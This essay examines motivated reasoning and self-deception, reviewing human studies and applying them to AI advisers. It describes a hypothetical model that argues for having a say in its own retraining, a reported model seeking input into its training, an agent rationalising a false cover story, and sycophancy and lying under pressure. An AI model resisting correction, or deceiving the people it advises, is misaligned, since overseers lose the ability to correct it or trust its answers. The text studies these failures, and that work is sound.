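# Motivated reasoning and self-deception in AI advisers

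## How an honest adviser can mislead

Motivated reasoning is searching for or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion for some reason other than its truth, such as a wish or an interest. It can end in self-deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) describes as acquiring and keeping a belief despite strong contrary evidence because desires or emotions favour it. Most of the literature on both is about people. But people now take advice from AI systems, which developers shape by rewarding some answers over others, so these systems could have the same fault.

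Imagine that a company plans to retrain one of its AI systems, and its policy staff first ask the system whether AI systems should have a say in decisions about their own retraining. The system reasons that those affected by a decision usually deserve a hearing, and that a system may know things about its own workings that its developers don't. It also considers that human oversight depends on people being able to correct a system whether or not it agrees. It concludes that AI systems should have a say, and it believes what it tells the staff. The staff have no way to check whether the answer is right, but they know that retraining could remove the system's current goals, so if it has goals at all, it has a stake in the answer.

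The system in the example is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. Later, in post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scorers happen to like answers with a certain slant, training rewards the slant too, even if nobody intended it.

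Many models also write out visible reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and sometimes it is one. It can also be a rationalisation, a set of reasons for a conclusion the model reached on other grounds. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that, after further training on flawed data, produced reasoning that looked genuine but worked towards a predetermined outcome.

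Something close to the retraining example has already happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes interviews in which the model asked for input into its own training and deployment, though only as a party to be consulted. When given a choice of changes to its circumstances, it ranked input into its successor's development among its highest priorities. It also said it could not fully distinguish endorsing something from having been shaped to endorse it, and in 74% of its answers in one set of interviews it added that training might be the only reason it was answering positively. Anthropic considers this concern valid but does not treat the model's raising it as evidence of distortion, because the training data may contain a lot of discussion of it. That seems right, and for the same reason the disclaimer is not evidence of unusual self-knowledge.

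The pretrained model's answers in these consultations are more suggestive. They were scattered and sometimes incoherent, and most views settled early in post-training. Post-training may have made the model capable of a stable opinion, or it may have favoured one opinion over others, but the interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Honest, truthful and undeluded

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define three properties of an AI system, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

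- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

An honest system says only what it believes, and an undeluded system believes only what is true, so a system that is both is truthful. A system that is only honest can still say false things that it believes. The retraining system is assumed to be honest. If the right answer is that AI systems should have no such say, then the system is deluded, and it passes its false belief on to the staff by honestly stating it. Evans and colleagues treat honesty, truthfulness and freedom from delusion as matters of degree in practice. They count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, but they think it may be possible to build a completely honest one.

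Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty a probabilistic form. Let Y be the thing in question and let Pr_A stand for the probabilities that the system itself assigns. An answer y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

for every possible answer ŷ. In words, the honest answer is the system's own best guess. Even a system with limited knowledge can always meet that standard, whereas truthfulness may demand knowledge it does not have.

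The formula also shows that a small distortion can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a fair weighing of the arguments would give "AI systems should have a say" a probability of 45%, and a motive raises it to 55%. The adviser's honest answer then changes from no to yes. Staff who hear only the answer cannot tell that a shift of ten percentage points changed it.

In the same work, Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a system that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess the answer will be honest exactly when it is truthful. The proof concerns agents that make the best possible use of their model of the world. Motivated reasoning is a way of failing to do that, so the result does not guarantee that an honest AI adviser prone to it will be truthful.

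*Martingale Score* (2025) distinguishes truthfulness and honesty from truth-seeking, the process of weighing evidence and finding things out. Motivated reasoning is a fault in this process, so it can be present even when the conclusion is true. The retraining system, for example, might be right by luck.

### Why sincerity looks like enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that someone who cannot check an answer depends on both the reliability and the sincerity of the speaker. In daily life, people often treat sincerity as enough. When a local tells a visitor that the station is on the left, the visitor only has to worry about a prank, because locals know where the station is. This habit is more tempting with an AI adviser, because it seems that engineers might one day measure whether the system is lying, but not whether it is right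 about the ethics of retraining.

Suppose the engineers succeed, and the staff have proof that the system is sincere. They then know that the system believes what it says. To conclude that the belief is true, they also need some reason to think that the system forms true beliefs on questions of this kind. In medicine or engineering, a track record can provide that reason. Philosophical questions seldom produce a track record, and a later section explains why.

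Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness instead of honesty, in part because a sincere but deluded system would pass an honesty check. Their standard forbids a statement if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have known that. Someone still has to judge how likely a statement is to be false, and the staff cannot do that on the retraining question.

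Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also measured honesty and accuracy separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked language models about plain facts, once neutrally and once under pressure to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Those models are now old, and Ren and colleagues attributed the differences in honesty mainly to how each developer had trained its models. The models also made false statements despite holding true beliefs, which is the reverse of the failure in the retraining example. Still, a good score for accuracy clearly didn't imply a good score for honesty, or vice versa.

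### Five ways of being wrong

Suppose that the answer about retraining is false. A system could have come to give it in at least five ways.

- A lie. The system believes that AI systems should have no say and states the opposite so that the staff will give it one.
- Ordinary error. The system drew a reasonable conclusion from a bad sample, perhaps because far more people had written in favour of consulting AI systems than against. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, grants the equivalent for voters: people who care only about accuracy can end up with false political beliefs if they meet misleading information.
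- Lack of skill. The evidence was adequate and no motive was at work, but the system reasoned badly. It might have slid from "AI systems have useful information about retraining" to "AI systems should have a say in it".
- Agreement to please. The wording of the question hinted that the staff were sympathetic, and the system went along. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, describes language models as favouring stated positions over the truth, a tendency that worsens as models get larger.
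- Motivated error. The system believes its answer and had the evidence and the skill to do better, but it gave one side an easier ride, because it stood to gain or because training had rewarded that conclusion. In people, Williams notes, the bias can work through seeking out congenial evidence, holding it to a lower standard, or forgetting the rest.

In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) also distinguishes self-deceived people from those whose false beliefs come just from stupidity or lack of information. His example is a businesswoman who sees the signs that her business will fail but maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan.

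What marks motivated error is that the belief would change if the motive were absent and the evidence stayed the same.

| Source of the false answer | Does the statement match the belief? | With the motive gone and the evidence unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | The statement changes, the belief stays |
| Ordinary error | Yes | Nothing changes |
| Lack of skill | Yes | Nothing changes |
| Agreement to please | Usually not | The statement changes, the belief usually stays |
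| Motivated error | Yes | The belief changes, and the statement with it |

The entries for agreement to please include the word "usually" because a wish for approval can distort what an adviser believes as well as what it says. When it distorts the belief, the case is motivated error, with approval as the motive.

The test requires the evidence to stay the same, which is hard to arrange. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that common experiments on people often break this kind of condition. In one design, participants read identical information that the experimenter attributes either to their own party or to its opponents. The label changes what they would like to be true, but it can also change other things that affect their reasoning, such as how far they trust the source. An experimenter who tells a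 model that it is about to be retrained runs the same risk, because the message gives the model both a stake and information about who is asking and why. If the answer then changes, the cause may be that information rather than the stake.

The test also has to be applied to the belief, which nobody observes directly. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model must have absorbed it to do well in training, or the model says it once the experimenter removes an incentive to say otherwise. Ren and colleagues use something like the third, treating whatever a model says consistently when it isn't under pressure as its belief. This is sensible for plain facts, and in their experiments the models later reported that they had lied. But the method assumes that an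 incentive changes what a model says without changing what it believes. If the incentive had changed the belief too, the method would wrongly classify the model as lying. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, which would rule out the question about retraining.

It can be hard to tell whether an adviser is lying or has deceived itself. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks) has to allocate work among people, two of whom have privately refused to work with a third. The agent considers a cover story, that one of the two is especially well suited to a different task. In its visible reasoning, it first acknowledges that this is false, then concludes "it's not a lie". The statement would have been a lie at the start of that passage. The text alone doesn't show whether, by the end, the agent had talked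 itself into something it sincerely accepted or had only written down an excuse.

A motive can also come from training. If reinforcement learning repeatedly rewarded pro-consultation answers, the model will keep that bias even when it has no stake in the current question. It should then be compared with a second model that had the same evidence but never received the reward. Evans and colleagues suggest checking, across many similar hypothetical situations, whether a system's statements closely track its own benefit and hardly track the facts. They propose this pattern as a definition of an AI "lie" that makes no reference to belief, so a strong enough motivated error would count as a lie.

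### What a language model's belief could be

All of this assumes that a language model can believe things. A workable definition of a model's belief is an internal representation that something is true, which guides what the model says and does across many contexts. Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any beliefs these models have would be about statistical patterns in text, because developers train them from start to finish to predict pieces of text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues instead that internal representations drive part of what models do, which makes it possible that models have beliefs but doesn't prove it.

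Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, leaving aside whether it really has them. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, then used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less coherent.

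That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, at least on questions with a definite yes-or-no answer. Extending it to the ethics of retraining is a guess. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shifted during visible reasoning, so a system could begin a conversation with one view and sincerely hold another by the end. If the sceptics are right, the word "sincere" doesn't literally apply to models, but a motive could still skew a model's answers away from the evidence, and the staff would be no better off.

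Besides questioning a model, researchers can look for its beliefs through interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. To build a linear probe, the best-studied kind, researchers collect statements with known labels, such as true and false, record the activations at one layer and one point in the text, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. On new text, the sum scores how strongly the model treats a statement as true. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. A flawless probe of that kind would not flag the retraining answer, because the system believes it.

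## How people come to believe what suits them

Wanting something to be true is rarely enough to make a person believe it. For example, most people who want to be rich know they aren't. So a theory of motivated reasoning has to explain both why wishes shift beliefs at all and why they usually shift them only partway.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, an influential paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), argues that people who want a certain conclusion still try to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In her account, the wish affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People accept the conclusion if the case looks good enough, thinking the evidence led them there, and reluctantly give it up if they can't build a decent case.

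### Building the case

The bias can begin with the search for evidence. In experiments that Kunda helped to run, some participants came to see introversion as desirable and others extraversion, and all then recalled episodes from their own lives. Those who favoured introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and in a second experiment they recalled it faster. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, imagines a similar bias in a historian of philosophy who hopes that Plato shared her view. She searches the texts for signs that he did, consults the commentators she expects to agree, and finds some obscure support but misses obvious passages on the other side.

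A wish can also affect which rules people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness reports that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, then estimate the chance that the cab was green. Most people ignore how common green cabs are. But participants asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer used this information, and their estimates fell sharply when green cabs were rare. Kunda grants that the "lawyers" may have been thinking harder, since the experiment did not check whether they would also have used the information when it hurt their client.

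People tend to scrutinise evidence more harshly when it is unwelcome. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies with different methods, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both camps found more fault with the study that went against them, citing problems such as a small sample or a lack of controls. The criticisms were reasonable, but participants applied them according to whether they liked the result. By the end, the two camps were further apart than before. The experimenters had helped them find fault by supplying a list of criticisms, and before participants saw it, a single study moved both camps towards its conclusion.

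People can also protect a conclusion they like by stopping their reasoning once they reach it. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, whose theory Kunda discusses, held that people with different wishes may reason in much the same way but stop at different points. For example, a diner adding up the bill might pay if the total is lower than expected but add it up again if it is higher. He would then catch only the mistakes that would have cost him money, even though he did every sum honestly.

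Finally, people can reinterpret evidence that they can't avoid. Mele's example is Sid, who is fond of a classmate called Roz. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get and takes the refusal as a sign of love. Klein and Kunda found a milder version in an experiment with a history quiz. Participants saw a man get a perfect score, and expected to play either with or against him. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did. They supported this lower rating by deciding that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student would do better at it.

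But even the opponents rated him above average, and similar limits appear throughout the research. In a 1959 experiment, people who had agreed to describe a dull task as fun and exciting later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5. That was higher than the usual rating of about −0.45, but far less positive than what they had said aloud. Kunda suggests that they searched their memories for signs of having enjoyed the task and found only a few.

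How much information people have also seems to affect whether they believe what suits them. Several experiments found that people think better of someone they expect to date. But in one experiment, expecting to date a White woman did not affect how much White men liked her when they knew little more about her than her tastes in food and colours. Kunda suggests that they had too little information to justify liking her more. If so, giving people more information could sometimes make them more biased, though one null result is weak evidence for that.

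For years, critics argued that such findings could be explained without reference to people's wishes. Smokers who doubt a report on the dangers of smoking might be protecting themselves, or they might have always thought smoking fairly safe, in which case their doubt is reasonable given their earlier beliefs. Kunda tested this in 1987 by giving 161 students an article that linked caffeine to a serious disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine but were not at risk, heavy consumers were no less convinced than light ones. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the danger as modest. Earlier beliefs alone don't easily explain that pattern. The quiz experiment is even stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to be the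 man's partner or opponent, so their role gave them no information about his ability.

### Deceiver and deceived

The word "self-deception" suggests something odder than a biased search, with one person as both liar and dupe. Mele describes two paradoxes that follow if deceiving oneself is exactly like deceiving someone else, one about the state of mind and one about the process. First, a liar knows the truth and the victim doesn't, so a self-deceiver would have to believe something and its opposite at the same time. Second, a trick works only on someone who doesn't see through it, but self-deceivers would know exactly what they were doing.

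*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes two main positions on self-deception among philosophers and psychologists. Some take the comparison with lying seriously and hold that part of the self actively manipulates information. Others, on the "deflationary" side, think that talk of self-deception reads too much into what is just biased judgement.

The first side holds that self-deception requires a divided mind, but its members disagree about how deep the division goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amélie Rorty proposes one of the strongest divisions, in which the deceiving part is close to being a separate agent with its own beliefs and intentions. Donald Davidson requires only a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart. In both versions, the true belief remains unconscious but still influences the person. For instance,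 a Nazi official recognises at some level that he is involved in a great evil, and this recognition moves him to persuade himself that he isn't.

One can also divide the mind over time. Mele imagines a forgetful prankster, Ike, who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing this is false. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. This involves no paradox, because by then Ike has forgotten that he lied. But hardly anyone deceives themselves this way.

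Mele's own view is deflationary. He thinks a person is self-deceived in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold:

1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases how the person treats relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the ordinary way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence that the person has supports the opposite belief better.

Mele offers these conditions as sufficient, so there may be other kinds of self-deception. The fourth, for example, excludes people who searched so selectively that they never found the contrary evidence, though Mele would normally call them self-deceived too. None of the conditions requires an intention to deceive or a hidden true belief. Sid can come to think that Roz loves him without ever thinking that she doesn't.

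Critics reply that self-deceivers often behave as if they know the truth. The encyclopedia gives the case of Ellen, who insists that she is doing well in biology but won't look at her test results, ignores her teacher's email and dreads opening it. Mele answers that a suspicion would be enough to explain this, since Ellen can believe that she is doing well and also think there is a real chance that she isn't. He later added a condition of this sort to his list, as well as the condition that the person wrongly thinks they reasoned properly.

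In a commentary printed with Mele's article, the psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur asked how anyone could avoid threatening information without first recognising it as threatening. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) cites a good answer from Anthony Greenwald, who compared avoiding such information to throwing away junk mail. People can tell from the envelope that they don't want what is inside, so they throw it away without learning exactly what it was.

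Mele's account seems stronger for ordinary cases, since it relies only on biases that psychologists have found independently. If he is right, anyone who tries to detect self-deception by looking for a suppressed true belief, whether in a person or in a language model, may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

### Two attempts to find the hidden belief

Psychologists have tried to show that self-deceived people still hold the true belief. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, counted people as self-deceived only if they held two contradictory beliefs at the same time and a motive explained why they were unaware of one of them. They played recordings of voices and asked participants which were their own, while measuring bodily reactions such as changes in the skin's electrical conductance. Some participants denied that a voice was theirs while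 their skin reacted as it typically does when people recognise their own voice. Gur and Sackeim also varied the motive, expecting that people who had just failed at something would rather not be confronted with themselves. As they predicted, participants who had just failed more often misidentified their own voices, and those who had succeeded more often misidentified the voices of others.

Mele objects that a skin reaction is not a belief, since the body may respond to a familiar sound before the person has formed any view about whose voice it is. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, support this objection by reporting almost exactly the same results when the voice is not the participant's own. They also offer other explanations for the effects of success and failure. Sackeim and Gur replied to Mele that if only people's own reports can show what they believe,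 no experiment could ever detect an unconscious belief. That is a fair complaint about the standard of proof, but the experiment would still need to show that the skin reaction comes from recognizing the voice as one's own, rather than from finding it familiar.

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it, once before exercising and once after. The cover story, according to the Stanford University News Service, was a study of how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Before the second dip, some students learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others learned that they tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was healthy. Keeping an arm in the water for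 longer can't improve anyone's heart, so they were producing a sign of good health without its cause.

PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* reports that 29 students denied cheating on purpose and nine admitted it. About 60% of the deniers thought they had the healthier kind of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted cheating. We would expect this difference if the deniers had fooled themselves, because only someone unaware of cheating can take comfort from the result. But 20% of nine is about two people, and students who were willing to lie to the experimenter about cheating might also have lied about which kind of heart they thought they had.

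Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied shifting their tolerance on purpose also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele grants that the students tried to change the result, that they did so because they wanted to have healthy hearts, and that most of the denials were sincere. But he argues that people often don't know why they do what they do, so there is no need to suppose that the students knew it unconsciously. They may have relied on the common belief that nobody can control their pain threshold at will. Under Mele's conditions, the students could still be self-deceived without holding the second, unconscious belief.

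### A flattering test score

Chance and colleagues asked how long a self-serving belief lasts. They gave 71 people four general knowledge tests of ten questions each and paid 25 cents for each right answer. On the first test, half the participants had an answer key at the bottom and were told they could check their answers but should do their own work. This group reported an average of 7.9 right answers, compared with 4.5 in the control group. Before each of the other three tests, which had no key, everyone looked over the questions and predicted their score.

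In a second study, with 148 people, the answer key was available again for the third test. The table gives the average predicted score minus the average actual score.

| Group | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, key on test 1 | +1.34 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| First study, no key | +0.46 | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| Second study, key on tests 1 and 3 | +0.51 | −0.51 (with key) | +0.47 |
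| Second study, no key | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

In the first study, people who had used the answer key expected to do well without it, and their predictions became realistic only after two disappointing scores. In the second, participants' predictions were too high again after they had another chance to cheat. Chance and colleagues describe this as a slow decay of self-deception followed by a quick revival.

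The decay is clearer than the revival. On the last test, overprediction was almost the same in the second study, where it counts as "revived" (0.47), as in the first, where it counts as "decayed" (0.42). Only the second result was statistically significant, but that study also had more than twice as many participants with a key. Comparing each group with its own controls gives more support for a revival, since the gap is then 0.56 in the second study and 0.25 in the first.

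It is also unclear how much of this was motivated. People tend to find answers obvious once they have seen them, so they could honestly misjudge how many they would have known. Two findings suggest that a motive played some part. In the first study, people who scored higher on a self-deception questionnaire tended to overpredict more on the second test (a correlation of 0.40), but only in the group that had the answer key. And in an earlier experiment by the same team, people still predicted too high when paid for accuracy. Independent replications would be especially welcome because Gino and Ariely, two of the four researchers, also co-wrote a well-known 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted over fabricated data.

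### When a comfortable belief is cheap

A theory like Mele's has to explain why people don't deceive themselves all the time. In his example, an academic named Don wrongly believes that a journal was mistaken to reject his article. Before submitting it, Don had wanted just as badly for it to be finished, and the evidence was no clearer, but he kept revising for another week instead of convincing himself it was ready. Some philosophers conclude that Don must have unconsciously decided to deceive himself only about the rejection. Mele suggests that Don cared more about avoiding a mistake before he submitted, because submitting a bad article would have hurt him, while a grudge against the referees did him very little harm.

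Economists have built models around the same trade-off. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker describe people who enjoy hopeful beliefs but pay for them by making worse decisions. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Mindful Economics* (2016) covers a wider range of benefits, including motivation and self-esteem. A much simpler model in this spirit needs only four quantities:

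- p is the credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the evidence supports.
- b is the credence that the person ends up with.
- v is the benefit of believing, which could be comfort, an adviser's fee or being more convincing to others.
- k is the cost of error.

The person's overall payoff is the benefit minus the cost:

v·b − k(b − p)²

The cost grows with the square of the distortion, so a large distortion is much worse than a small one. To find the best b, set the derivative to zero, which gives v − 2k(b − p) = 0, and so

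b = p + v/(2k)

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of p = 0.4, with v = 0.2 and k = 0.5. Then b = 0.4 + 0.2/1 = 0.6. An honest reading of the evidence would have had a payoff of 0.08, and the distorted belief has one of 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. The person has moved from thinking the claim probably false to thinking it probably true, for a fairly small gain. If errors become cheaper while everything else stays the same, the distortion grows:

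| Cost of error (k) | Distortion, v/(2k) | Resulting credence (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When k falls to about 0.17, the credence reaches its maximum of 1. Raising k increases the penalty for error and shrinks the distortion, but never quite removes it, because the first small step away from the evidence adds almost no penalty and brings an immediate benefit. That would fit the finding that paying people for accurate predictions didn't stop them from overpredicting.

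The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has measured v and k for a real belief, and people don't work out their beliefs by calculus. It also omits the need for a plausible argument, which Kunda stressed, so it lets people believe anything if the consequences of being wrong are small enough. One could add a ceiling on b that depends on how good a case the person can build, and the ceiling would be higher where the evidence is ambiguous. People would then be most prone to wishful beliefs where being wrong has minor consequences and a plausible argument is easy to build.

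The formula also doesn't describe how the belief changes. *Self Deception as the Root of Political Failure* models people who throw away free information that would damage their self-image, because they like to feel good about the political side they have already chosen. A single vote rarely decides an election, so such errors do the voter little harm. In this model, a greater chance of casting the deciding vote doesn't necessarily lead to a better result, even though it gives people more reason to be careful.

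### Whether ability protects

Being careful or clever may not protect people from believing what suits them, though care does help with some mistakes. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But these people had no reason to prefer one answer. Kunda suspected that when people do have a preference, extra effort may make things worse by helping them build a better case for what they already want to believe. In 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

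Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has similarly argued, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists are sometimes affected. His best-known evidence is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), an experiment he ran with Ellen Peters and others on about 1,100 Americans. Some of them saw figures from a made-up trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients did better without the cream, since only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. But at first glance it seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number.

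Participants who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect on crime of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider among the most numerate. The most numerate seemed to use their skill mainly when they disliked the easy answer.

A later preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that numerate people were more biased, and neither did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. The claim that ability makes motivated reasoning worse is therefore now doubtful. But these results don't show that ability protects people either, since that would require finding less bias among numerate people.

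Researchers also dispute whether the gap comes from motives. Suppose someone has read a lot about gun control and reasonably concluded that bans reduce crime. A table that seems to show the opposite would surprise them, so it makes sense for them to check it more carefully than one they expected. If they are numerate, they will find that it doesn't. Someone with the opposite view would do the same with the opposite table, so the experiment would show a political gap even if everyone cared only about the truth. Tappin and colleagues raised this problem about experiments on party labels, and it is harder to avoid here because people come to the experiment with their politics already formed. A better test would randomly assign a new wish to people of differing ability, as Klein and Kunda did with the quiz partners and opponents, and then compare how far their judgements moved.

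## Advisers who believe their own biased advice

Financial advisers often earn more when a client buys one product rather than another. An adviser who keeps recommending the better-paying product may be lying, or may have come to believe it is the best choice. Because the advice sounds the same either way, experimenters have tried to tell the two cases apart by controlling when the adviser learns which product pays more.

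### Learning about the commission early or late

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which advisers recommended one of two investments, A or B, to a client and earned $1 if they recommended A. One group learned about the dollar before looking at the investments. The other group judged the investments privately before learning about the dollar, then gave their advice.

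In one version, B was better on average but riskier. Suppose A pays $2 or $4 with equal chances and B pays $1 or $7. B pays a dollar more on average, but an adviser can tell herself that a cautious client would prefer A. In another version, B was at least as good as A in every outcome, so advisers had much less excuse to recommend A. In a third, B was plainly better. The table gives the share of advisers who recommended A.

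| How B compared with A | Learned of the dollar before judging | Learned of it after judging |
|---|---|---|
| Better on average, but riskier | Over 60% | 33% |
| At least as good in every outcome | 53% | 25% |
| Plainly better | About 30% | About 30% |

Both groups knew about the dollar when they gave their advice, so an adviser willing to mislead a client for it could do so in either group. If all the bias were deliberate, we would expect similar figures in both columns. But advisers who learned about the dollar late had already compared the investments when they had no reason to favour A. To deceive themselves, they would have had to reverse a judgement they had just made. The gap between the columns is therefore a rough estimate of how many advisers recommended A only because they could first convince themselves it was the better investment.

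The gap disappeared when B was plainly better. About 30% of advisers still recommended A, and most of them presumably just wanted the dollar. But a weak excuse seems to have been enough to produce the gap, since it was about as wide when B could never do worse than A as when B carried a real risk.

The late group may also have felt guiltier. Recommending A feels worse to someone who has just decided that B is better, so the timing could have changed how many advisers were willing to lie without changing what they believed. Gneezy and colleagues addressed this with online experiments that also measured what advisers thought of the investments. Advisers who learned about the commission before judging the investments thought more highly of the one that paid it. They were also more likely to choose it for themselves, which they would have had no reason to do if they knew it was worse and were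 only lying to clients.

That is good evidence of sincerity, but people also like to be consistent. LSE Management's *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice* describes an experiment by Chen and Gesche with three options, one so risky that only someone who enjoys risk should want it. More than half the advisers recommended it when they got a small bonus for doing so, and almost nobody did without the bonus. The advisers then chose for themselves, with no bonus for anyone, and those from the bonus group were still more likely to take the risky option. Chen and Gesche suggest that these advisers wanted to see themselves as incorruptible, and that choosing something else would have meant admitting the bonus had swayed them.

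Whatever the explanation, the bias continued after the bonus ended. A test for motivated error therefore can't rely only on removing the motive afterwards, because the belief may remain.

### Bargainers who know their side

An earlier experiment used the same design on people arguing over a lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Each participant guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for any delay. If they failed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied,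 and they paid further fees. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after making both judgements.

Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. A wishful guess could lose them the bonus and lead them into an expensive deadlock, which makes it less likely that they were only pretending to believe in their own case.

However, the size of the effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who learned their side first, but the difference was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis of the old and new data combined favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for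 the drop in settlements. That seems generous, because their result supports the proposed mechanism but gives little reason to think that learning one's side early greatly affects whether people settle.

There is more evidence for the bias itself. In a series of experiments with the same lawsuit, plaintiffs' average guess of the judge's award was almost twice that of defendants. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Such talks often depend on what comparable districts pay, and each side tended to pick comparisons that helped its case. As Autor notes, these choices could have been a bargaining tactic, and the study wasn't an experiment.

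Warning people about the bias seems to do little. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that bargainers who had heard about it expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. They were just as biased as before and no more likely to settle. So the researchers tested a more demanding approach on 49 pairs of business students, requiring half the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Without the list, plaintiffs' guesses about the award averaged $21,783 higher than defendants', and nine of 26 pairs failed to settle. With the list, the difference was $4,676, and one of 23 pairs failed to settle.

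These numbers are small, and students had also read in the instructions that judges' awards tend to disappoint people on their side, so some may have adjusted their guesses to fit the hint. But if a hint were enough, the earlier warnings should have worked too. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, concludes from this literature that the bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to remove it. That is fair for warnings but too pessimistic about listing weaknesses. As for experience, Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found both lawyers and law students to be, on average, overconfident and self-serving in their judgements when they represent a client, so having a side to argue may be enough to motivate the bias.

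### Choosing when to find out

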